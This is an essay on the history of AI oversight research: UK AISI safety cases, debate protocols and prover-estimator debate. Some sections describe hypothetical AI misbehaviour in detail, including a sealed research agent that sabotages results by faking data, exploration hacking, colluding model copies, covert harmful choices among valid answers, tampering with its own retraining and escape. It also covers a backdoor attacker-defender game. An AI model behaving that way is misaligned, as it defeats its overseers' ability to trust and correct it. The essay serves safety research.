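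This kind of argument stops working when the model passes the tests. The company then has to show that the model won't do the damage, even though it could, and in 2024 nobody knew how to write that argument in full. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* proposed writing sketches instead. A sketch sets out the argument for one safety method in detail, with guesses in place of the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Other researchers can then look for holes in it, and each hole becomes a research problem.

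The institute hoped to become a hub for this work. It had begun collaborating with two leading AI companies, the nonprofits Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl then worked.

The plan treated debate and amplification as open questions. It listed several matters on which researchers strongly disagreed, including whether such methods would still work once AI systems were better than people at the tasks in question, and whether mathematical proofs could ever establish anything useful about the most advanced models. Irving's employer was thus treating his best-known idea as unproven. A safety case based on debate would have to answer these questions, so the plan gave the institute a practical reason to fund theory. Its Alignment Team took this up in its May 2025 research agenda and in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

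### The Safety Case Team and the people it needed

The institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving explained that they split the team because different risks turned out to need different kinds of work from an outside body. Companies already had defences against people who want to use AI to make biological weapons, so the institute could simply try to break those defences.

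When the institute started work on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to, no company had any defences in place. The institute's researchers therefore had to invent some, with one team simulating the defence and another attacking it. Alignment, which means getting a model to have the right aims, was even harder to test. Irving wrote that researchers disagree widely about how plausible loss of control is and how it would happen.

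His job also changed. He estimated that about 80% of his advisory work was at first on safety cases and 20% on everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, about 80% was broad advice to most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and 20% was on alignment. These rough figures cover only his technical advice, not all his working hours. They suggest that a chief scientist in government gets steadily less time for any one research problem, including his own, so other people would need to work on the theory.

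The institute later hired several scalable-oversight researchers. Jacob Pfau became a research scientist there while also working on scalable oversight as a PhD student at New York University, according to his profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His interests include finding ways to test oversight methods and using AI to do alignment research.

Simon Marshall, a research scientist on the Alignment Team, works mainly on how complexity theory can help with alignment, usually through debate. He came from quantum computing, in which he took a PhD at Leiden. His favourite result from that time is a proof that if ordinary computers could compute everything quantum computers can, then, under some light extra assumptions, the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists would find that very surprising.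 Marshall had also worked with Beth Barnes, who had debated physics problems for OpenAI, on an early version of the model-testing work that became the nonprofit METR.

Marie Buhl was a safety case researcher. In October 2024 she was still at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by 2026 she was a researcher at the institute and had written about the dangers of automating alignment research. Benjamin Hilton, the Head of Alignment, had worked for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and before that in the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the trade department. He ran the team, while people like Marshall and Irving did the mathematics. His experience of Whitehall may be useful to theorists who depend on it for money, although Irving found that ministers and officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results.

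### Christiano's job at the Commerce Department

Christiano had ties to the British effort before he took a job with the American one. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the UK institute's forerunner, appointed him to its advisory board alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also partnered with ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's nonprofit that tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. ARC Evals checked, among other things, whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running.

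Christiano was a theorist, but he was also a natural choice to run tests. He was one of the first five members of a trust that could choose some of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic required the trustees to have no financial stake in the company. He left the trust in April 2024 to take the government post, according to a notice included in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

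Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported Christiano's appointment on 16 April. His title was head of AI safety, but the U.S. Department of Commerce gave him the narrower job of testing models for capabilities that could threaten national security. He would also advise on how to run such tests and reduce any risks found. The department's account of his career covered his nonprofit's theoretical research, the testing group and his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It did not mention debate or amplification, whereas Hogarth had begun his description of Irving with debate.

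The institute had a wider remit than the job. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, discussed it that July at an event recorded in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. She said the institute was unusual for a government body because it combined testing, guidance and research. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why a testing agency should do fundamental research. She replied that NIST had a long record of it, and agreed with him that the research was there to inform the guidance. She added that it should also inform the tests.

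Under that policy, theoretical work could be justified if it improved a test or a guideline. The institute had just released seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, in draft, for how developers could prevent people from misusing their models for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Debate is meant for a different problem and had no clear place in that programme.

Irving therefore had much more freedom than Christiano. He wrote his own list of topics and began with one that led back to his earlier research, while Christiano got a specific task tied to a presidential order with deadlines. The American institute also had much less money in 2024. Congress had provided up to $10 million to set it up, while Allen put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year. With a small budget and deadlines to meet, the American institute was unlikely to spend much on theory,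 even if its head of safety wanted to.

### Objections at NIST

Before the department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the long-term future of humanity should be a priority) would damage the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone, reportedly on the orders of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

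VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter, but did not name anyone who had threatened to leave or make clear whether its sources worked at NIST. Its report is enough to show some discontent, but not how widespread it was.

Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, partly defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that the president's order gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also understood why the scientists were worried. NIST was known for careful measurement, he said, and it was now supposed to build tests for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists.

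VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and had received no reply by publication. When the department announced the appointment, Raimondo called the new leaders the best in their fields, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said they would help build the measurement science behind safe AI. Neither mentioned the complaints. After the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano a "doomer" in its headline because he had once estimated a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom. Kelly came closest to answering the critics in July, when she cited Christiano's part in inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback as evidence that the institute had the right people.

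Christiano's critics objected to his associations and his views on risk, not his mathematics. But oversight theorists study systems that don't exist yet, and such work invites the same suspicion at NIST, an agency built around measurement. The UK institute, which Irving joined, was new and had no established scientific staff who might object.

### What they published in office

In June 2024, two months after Irving started the job, he and Jonah Brown-Cohen posted *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, about what their 2023 theorem had left unsolved. Most of the theory Irving published as a government employee came out in 2025 and 2026.

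Two theoretical papers listing Christiano as an author came out during his first six months in office. According to a footnote in each, he did the work before April 2024, while he was still at the Alignment Research Center. Both papers concern how far one can trust a computation without redoing it, but neither is about debate or amplification.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, and colleagues (2024) studied sabotage as a game between an attacker and a defender. For example, the attacker might choose a program that labels emails as spam or not spam. One email, called the trigger, is then picked at random. The attacker inserts a backdoor by altering the program so that it mislabels the trigger but labels almost all other emails as before. The defender receives either the original program with a random email or the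 altered program with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert a backdoor that nobody could detect.

A defender with unlimited computing power can look at how the program labels random emails, predict the right label for the email in question and raise the alarm if the program's label is different. This works when the share of emails that the attacker has changed is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of emails that programs of this type can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is 100, the attacker must have changed far fewer than one email in a hundred.

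A defender limited to polynomial time can still win if the program is of a type that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. The paper proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for efficient programs in general. Barnes and Christiano had found a similar limit in debate, where the guarantees weakened when the debaters had limited computing power.

The other paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), is about estimates that fall short of proof. It describes a hypothetical program that reads arguments about a quantity and gives its best guess. The example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no other information, each digit is expected to be 4.5 on average, so the guess is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5,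 and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the guess equals the true total, 78.

They proposed that such a program should never be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that the next proof would probably raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. This was hard to achieve. For one of their two test problems, they proved that finding a simple formula whose errors met a precise version of this condition was at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. They hoped such estimators might eventually help people understand what neural networks do.

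The backdoor paper left open how much easier it can be to defend a program than to learn it. In May 2025, UK AISI's Alignment Team included that question in its list of problems for outside researchers.

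## 2025: The UK institute's plan for a safety case based on debate

In May 2025 the UK institute's Alignment Team published a research agenda and a sketch of how a company could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The team knew the argument had gaps. They wrote it out to find them, and planned to give each one to researchers who could work on it.

### From a sketch to a list of problems

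In its agenda, UK AISI wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable once AI systems pass human level. The team also thought that alignment researchers often chose elegant or easily tested problems because it was hard to see which ones mattered most. A safeguard based on debate needs both an affordable way to train the debaters and a theoretical reason to think it will work on stronger models. A sketch of the whole safety case shows all the parts together, including the missing ones.

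The team hoped many of the missing parts would turn out to be well-defined problems in fields such as complexity theory and game theory. An expert could then solve one without learning everything else about alignment, and the institute could fund the work with grants. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

They began with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deception. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, or use it for safety research without fearing sabotage. The team wanted an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process will produce honesty if it has enough time, data and computing power. Such a proof doesn't show that a real training run has enough of these, so they wanted to combine it with tests of models and studies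 of their internal workings. They thought tests of today's models were too weak on their own, and that proving a whole neural network safe was probably too hard.

### A researcher in a sealed data centre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, describes an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy of the system advises the staff and can't run any code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. The staff send it a question, such as how to make a model forget part of what it has learned. It spends perhaps twelve hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

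The agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking data or hiding a bug in its code, and the company might then rely on a safety method that doesn't work. Unlike the models covered by the institute's hacking template, this agent has the skill to do harm, so the company has to argue that it won't do any. No earlier sketch had made that argument in detail or relied mainly on theory about training.

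The company trains the agent through debate. The team had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol they had not yet published, in which Alice breaks her answer into sub-claims and Bob gives each one a probability. To call the agent safe, the company must show that the agent has learned to debate well, that good debaters give mostly correct answers, that the agent will stay that way in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

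### Learning to debate well

Two debaters are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing how it plays. The company has to show that training has brought its debaters close to equilibrium. It would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play this well, and records showing that further training has almost stopped improving their play.

It would also have to rule out a false plateau, where small changes don't help a debater but a very different strategy would. Computers can quickly find the equilibrium of some simple games whose situations all fit in a table, but debates in English don't fit in one. The team had little other evidence on this point. They thought the main threat was exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They called this "mostly a hunch" and left the box for evidence blank.

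Suppose Alice reports data from an experiment she never ran. Bob notices, and would win the debate by pointing it out. If he never does, training never rewards him for it, and the debates seem to have plateaued. Alice and Bob may be copies of the same model, so they could have the same reason to keep quiet.

The company therefore needs evidence that its debaters aren't passing up large rewards. It could freeze Alice and go on training Bob against her. If he can't reduce her winnings by much, she was probably playing close to her best. The company could also have a trusted model write many replies to each argument and keep the best, to estimate how much a debater should gain by trying harder. The team didn't know whether any such method would work, and called this a major gap. But they preferred this approach to looking for hidden motives, because nobody can define those precisely, and this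 approach only requires measuring whether a debater could have earned more.

### From good debating to true answers

Debate is meant for cases where nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth, so the sketch compares them with an imaginary exhaustive debate. This debate follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a human judge about each. A real debate follows only one of these paths. The team compared it to Go, in which a single game between strong players is some evidence about which moves were best.

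The company then has to prove that the agent's answers nearly match those of the exhaustive debate. The main obstacle was obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even an honest debater can't find. The team expected the new protocol to handle them when the arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't change the conclusion. A conclusion that needs twenty independent sub-claims to be true is 82% likely if each is 99% likely, but only 54% likely if each is 97% likely. The team didn't yet know how to show that real research arguments are stable, and left that box blank too. Their protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

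The exhaustive debate could itself reach false conclusions. An experienced researcher may be right about which experiment is worth running without being able to argue for it step by step. A dishonest debater can also use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, as with "iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates. Cross-examination catches that trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. The team hoped that a later protocol would combine the two.

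Finally, the judges have to be good enough. The company would train a model to imitate human judges, so both the people and the model could introduce errors. Random mistakes should even out over many debates, but a bias that all the judges share won't. The team suggested testing judges in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though a good judge of mathematics may be a poor judge of other things. They expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

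### Living with the remaining errors

A system that seemed honest in training may have been pretending, or may meet new situations in use. The company therefore keeps training it throughout its use, with debates to judge every action it takes and updates at regular intervals. The company also holds several further debates about the finished paper, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

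Some errors will still get through. Since nobody knows where the judges' blind spots are, the team assumed that the agent would use every error to do as much damage as possible. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run, and debate misses one bad action in a thousand. The agent can then take about ten bad actions. The company is safe if faking a convincing result requires fifty bad actions, but not if it requires five. The team did not estimate how many would be needed.

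Resetting the data centre stops the agent from building on earlier sabotage. Without resets, a hundred runs would give it about a thousand bad actions to work with. The team admitted that separate runs might still work towards the same goal without communicating, because they're the same system. They also worked out the argument only for false research papers, and listed malicious code and the agent's escape as two other dangers.

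They also suggested a formula for the company's total loss over *T* decisions, compared with using a perfectly aligned system. Leaving out constant factors, it is at most

*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions between updates, and *ε*′ is the share of errors left after debate training. Suppose the company updates the model every ten decisions and *ε*′ is 0.1%. Over a million decisions, the first term comes to 10,000*ρ* and the second to 1,000*ρ*. Over a hundred million, both come to 100,000*ρ*. After that the errors left by debate cost more than the delay between updates, so updating more often hardly helps.

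The formula is useful only if *ρ* is small, because if one decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining the model afterwards would be too late. The team accepted that this requirement probably rules out the most dangerous systems. They hoped that an earlier, weaker system, kept under careful conditions, could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe. They concluded that the argument as a whole was not strong with current techniques, and in the forum version of the sketch they added that they weren't confident of filling the gaps in it.

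### Handing out the gaps

The AI Security Institute later sorted the gaps into lists of problems for different fields. The list for complexity theorists covered debate at the greatest length. Error correction lets engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts, and the institute asked whether something similar could make a fragile argument stable. It also asked how to define honesty as something weaker than being right, which might let debate return a model's best guess when no certain answer exists.

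UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covered models that hold back during training, and its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* examined how incentives shape what strategic AI systems do. UK AISI gave the problem of human judges to cognitive scientists.

The Alignment Team also worked on some of these problems itself. A week after the sketch, it published *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The paper begins by assuming that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose in advance a rule that picks out up to 1% of questions and rewrite the judges' answers to them. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular 1% of human judgements being right.

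It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should apply to. Questions about a certain statistical trick might make up 0.5% of the questions people normally face, and human judges might get all of them wrong. Debaters who had learned to exploit that trick might then steer every debate towards it. The judges would be wrong every time, even though they met the 1% standard on ordinary questions.

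A reader asked how anyone could find the right percentage without correct answers to check against. The team suggested having larger and more expert groups of people check some answers, or raising the percentage until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method sets the safety margin by how much usefulness people are willing to lose, which the team admitted was not ideal. Irving later gave an example of a shared bias that would affect this plan. Companies want to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

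### Harm hidden among good answers

Debate is meant to reward correct answers, but many questions have several. In 2025 Pfau and Irving pointed out that a hostile model could exploit this. For example, a company might ask a model for twenty experiments over a year, each with many equally good designs, half of which would miss a particular flaw in the company's models. An indifferent model would choose a design that misses the flaw about ten times. A hostile model could do so all twenty times, and no single design would look wrong.

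To fix this, they proposed another game. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers harmful, and Alice gives an answer without seeing the test. If the test doesn't label her answer harmful, she wins. If it does, Bob wins as long as he can write an answer that is about as good and passes. If Alice favours any one answer, Bob can pick a test that labels it harmful. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is therefore to choose at random among all the good answers.

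A reader objected that Alice could still give harmful answers half the time. The reply was that the saboteur's plan depends on many choices serving the same hidden aim, which random choices rarely do. Pfau and Irving didn't know whether the game would work for models with limited computing power. Another idea is to narrow the choice by accepting only answers that meet some arbitrary numerical condition. But the AI Security Institute points out that a model could keep rewording the answer it wanted until it passed.

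### Theorems that allow for a human judge

Irving and Marshall gave theorists a rule of thumb that, to matter to AI safety, a theorem about interactive proofs should relativise. This means it should still hold when everyone can consult the same oracle, such as human judgement.

Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE fails this test because it turns logic into algebra. It uses 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so that "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier then tries other numbers, such as 5 and 3, because a false claim that looks right for 0 and 1 will almost certainly be wrong for numbers picked at random. This works for formulas. A person judging whether an experiment supports a claim, however, can suppose that its data are real or that they are fake, but not that "the data are real" has the value 5.

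Debate passes the test because the debaters put only ordinary questions to the judge. Irving and Marshall warned that passing was not enough, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the machines. They also accepted that someone might find a useful result that failed the test. *How to Avoid Debate*, by the MIT researchers Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, passes the test but uses only one prover. Its verifier checks a small sample of the oracle's answers, which is enough if a few wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion.

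### What the critics said

One commenter on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argued that it moved most of the difficulty of alignment into exploration hacking. In the commenter's example, the debaters know a password that people could check but would never guess. Ordinary training won't make them reveal it, because neither will ever type it by accident. The commenter thought that a guarantee covering this case would mean getting an AI to tell people everything it knows that they could verify, which would be almost as hard as alignment itself. The commenter also doubted that debaters would ever reach a clear plateau. The team said that the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before, but found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable.

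Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up competing to manipulate the judge. The team was unsure too, but thought honesty had a better chance than in an ordinary debate, because a debater here can lose over a single inconsistency and can't bury it among many other claims. They agreed that the weakest part of the sketch was its claim that the company could tolerate errors, since the agent might tamper with its own retraining or persuade staff to relax the rules.

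Charlie Steiner asked why debate was needed at all if people's judgements were good enough to train on. The team answered that people can often recognise a flaw they would never have found, and that the debaters pick out the one sub-claim the judge needs to consider.

A longer exchange began when a commenter named Wei worried that debate would confront judges with questions unlike any they had faced before. Wei said that people handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and can go wrong in ways that are hard to undo. Nobody can say exactly where human philosophical ideas stop working, Wei added, and an adversary would exploit the mistakes. Irving replied that Newton's laws are wrong at very high speeds, but physicists can know roughly where they have been tested. A debater could similarly argue that a question lies beyond the limits of the judges' theories, and the judges could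 decline to answer it. This would leave some of the AI's knowledge unused, and Irving accepted that it would fail in a world where only perfect answers were good enough. Wei replied that decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, is far more confusing than the physics example.

Chen, Kalai and Xi questioned the assumptions that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Irving has said that debate needs two similar models, because a much stronger debater could make arguments that the other couldn't answer. A company could use two copies of one model, but copies are more likely to collude than two different models.

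*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written by specialists in safety engineering, argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not enough of the practice. Established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas many AI versions try to justify a finished system. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because training and checking continue while the agent is in use. However, the sketch's hazard analysis properly covers only one of the three dangers it lists.

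A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Buhl and Irving, raised a further problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They warn that debate may not work for automated safety research, because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

### Adversaria and Basinland

Critics who demanded guarantees against a hostile system had a different problem in mind from people who hoped to get by without them. Irving named these two views of the problem on 28 October 2025, in a keynote at a conference that the institute held with the research group FAR.AI. He borrowed the idea from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard and whether cryptography is possible.

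In the world Irving called Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers asked for and what they meant. One weak point can be fatal, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it makes people feel safe. Developers would need more time, a much deeper understanding of intelligence and strict limits on how they use their systems.

In Basinland, training can settle in many places, like water collecting in the basins of a landscape, and a system that starts near a good basin tends to end up there. The hard part of alignment is finding a good basin, and several imperfect methods may together find one. Irving said that nobody knows which world is real, and that people could live in Basinland without knowing it.

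In Adversaria, even if a debate protocol is right 99.9% of the time, the system can choose which cases it gets wrong. The safety case would need proofs that hold against an opponent and an exploration guarantee that nobody can yet provide. In Basinland, debate would only have to reward honesty reliably enough to bring a system near a good basin. A protocol with an incomplete proof could still be worth using, and ordinary experiments would be better evidence of whether it worked.

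Irving favoured methods that would help in either world. He thought debate needed to be combined with ways of looking inside models, since a system trained only on its outputs might learn too slowly or find shortcuts. Those methods need someone to say which behaviour is good, and debate could help with that. He also said there was a real chance that none of the institute's approaches to alignment would work. He argued that evidence the problem was fundamentally hard would still be useful, because governments could consider it when deciding how much time was needed and which systems to allow.

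## 2025 to 2026: New theorems about debate

The institute's safety case sketch relied on a protocol that was not published until June 2025, a month after the sketch. Irving developed the protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, his former colleagues at Google DeepMind. Two more results followed in 2026, one on how little of a debate the judge has to read and one on a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument.

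### An opponent who gives odds

In the older debates, Bob had to name the wrong step in Alice's argument. He lost to obfuscated arguments because he couldn't do this. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice chooses which step to argue about next.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which Alice has written a large pull request, a proposed change to a program. Under the older rules, Bob might claim that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob objects to a step that calls a library. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

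That works if Bob can find the bug. Reviewers can often tell that a piece of code probably has bugs without being able to find them. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

Under the new rules, Bob first gives a probability that the change works. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, for example that certain tests pass and that they cover the cases that matter. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. Alice picks one and says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. That sub-claim becomes the new main claim, and she splits it the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last sub-claim directly.

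Alice gains points when Bob's figures contradict each other or the judge in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they err in the other direction. The stakes rise every round, and Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice splits her claim only once in a debate, and the change works. First, "works" or "doesn't work" is drawn at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets 1 point if the draw matches her answer. She can then win up to 4 points if Bob's probability for the whole change doesn't fit his probabilities for the tests, and up to 16 if the judge finds that he misjudged the test she picked. If Bob is honest and says 100% throughout, she gets 1 point.

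Now suppose Bob lies and says the change has a 20% chance of working. Alice can expect only 0.2 points from the draw. If he gives honest figures for the tests, they imply that the change works, which contradicts his 20%, and she collects 80% of the 4 points, or 3.2. To avoid the contradiction in this example, he would have to understate one of the test figures by at least 20 percentage points, and she would collect 20% of the 16 points, again 3.2. Either way she expects 3.4 points instead of 1, so Bob does better by telling the truth.

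### When nobody can find the bug

Now suppose the change doesn't work because one of its twenty modules has a bug. Alice and Bob have both seen the program crash, but neither knows which module caused the crash. Alice claims that the change works because each module is correct.

Bob says that the change has no chance of working and that each module has a 95% chance of being correct. Alice gets nothing from the draw or for inconsistency, because Bob's figures are consistent if exactly one module is faulty. She picks a module and says that 95% is too low. Nineteen times out of twenty she is right and wins 5% of 16 points, or 0.8. One time in twenty she has picked the faulty module and loses 95% of 16 points, or 15.2. On average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess the faulty module and would have lost nineteen debates out of twenty.

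In general, Bob's figures can be wrong as long as Alice can't predict in which direction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an imaginary procedure to prove that such figures exist. Bob starts by treating all possible answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could use some test to tell his figures from the truth, the procedure shifts them a little in the direction that defeats the test. They show that no useful tests remain after a limited number of shifts. Bob's final strategy is the list of shifts, which he can compute by consulting Alice's strategy at each step.

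Bob's work stays within a fixed multiple of Alice's only if she splits each claim into a few parts at a time. In the current version of the proof, each extra part multiplies the bound on his work by about eight. Nobody could run the procedure, since every shift requires knowing the true answer. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but he would have to be found through training.

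Theorists call the two parts of such a result completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a minimum score, 1 point in the example, against any Bob, provided that her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every sub-claim in it. Soundness means that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice below that score with computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. If she answers 70% of questions correctly, he can hold her average to about 0.7 points. Developers could therefore use Alice's average score to judge whether training had worked, provided that it had produced a Bob who can do this.

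### The price of stability

Bob could not profit from lying about the working pull request because the example assumed that errors grow at most fourfold between the tests and the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this limit on error growth *stability* and measure it with a number *ρ*. If Bob's probability for every sub-claim is off by at most *ε*, his probability for the main claim can be off by at most *ρε*. In the example *ρ* is 4, which is also why the stakes rise from 1 to 4 to 16.

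The argument about the twenty modules is much less stable, because the change works only if all twenty are correct. Suppose they are, and Bob lies by giving the same figures as before. Alice then wins 0.8 points every time, less than the 1 point she would get from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying. With a thousand modules, he could give each a 99.9% chance of being correct, and she would win 0.016 points, hardly more than a dishonest Alice gets. When every part of an argument has to hold, Bob can always divide a lie into small errors about each part.

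Alice therefore has to supply enough overlapping tests that the change is still very likely to work even if a few of them are worthless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is always possible when each basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it. Their method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, takes a majority vote among unreliable parts.

Independence is the weak point. Twenty tests that all use the same faulty copy of a database amount to one test, and nothing in the protocol would reveal this. The two hundred experiments that all rest on one assumption have the same problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that safety doesn't depend on stability, but does depend on independence if Alice uses voting to make her argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent, and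 leave the question open.

In the acknowledgements, Irving and his co-authors thank the proof checker Lean for rejecting his incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. The main theorem of June 2025 still relied on a faulty definition of stability, according to a footnote in the July 2026 version. Three university researchers found the mistake, fixed it and joined the paper as authors. The original definition limited Bob's error on each sub-claim given the answers to earlier ones, while the current one limits his error on each sub-claim overall.

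### What Barnes objected to

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, commented on the forum post that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes had wanted a way to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest long arguments.

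By that standard the protocol fails on her own example. The proof that the 617-digit number isn't prime is as unstable as the argument about the modules, because every step has to hold. Yet a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, unlike the factor hidden in the liar's ranges. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect this difference. She also called the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version. Irving agreed, but the title still includes the phrase.

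She also hoped that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, perhaps because a debater who knows something can usually give a short, stable argument for it. Nobody knows how often that is true. Jacob Pfau suggested testing it by having two debaters see a proof in a textbook and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the book. They would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, much as researchers argue about which experiment to run next. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

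Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs for Lean to check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help if most arguments fall clearly into one group or the other.

One further limit of the protocol, even for stable arguments, is that soundness holds only on average over a set of questions. If stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on at most 1% of the questions, and training has come close enough to equilibrium, the theorem implies that she is wrong on fewer than 5% of them. It doesn't identify which ones, and the score from a debate about one pull request is only weakly related to whether that pull request works.

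The other limit is that this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply to it. The proof builds Bob's strategy by studying one particular Alice, so a strategy that works against her may do badly against an Alice who has learned something new. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

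### Twenty-three bits

Oversight methods are meant to save people's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read, across the question and the debate, to always decide correctly when the honest debater plays well. The debate can be any length.

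Their basic result applies the cross-examination from doubly-efficient debate to circuits. Any computation on questions of a fixed length can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1.

Suppose a circuit has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates. Alice says its final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes 20 bits, then looks up Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, and otherwise Alice wins.

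If Alice is telling the truth, she can write down the real outputs, and every gate that Bob might name will pass. If she is lying, the real final output is 1. She could write 1, but then Bob can point to that gate to show that her claim is false. If she writes 0, either that output doesn't follow from the gate's inputs or one of those inputs is also false. Bob can trace the false values back through the circuit until he reaches a gate with true inputs and a false output. He must reach one because the judge can look up the bits of the question, so Alice can't lie about those.

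The judge therefore reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits for any circuit. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to this limit, which is about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates.

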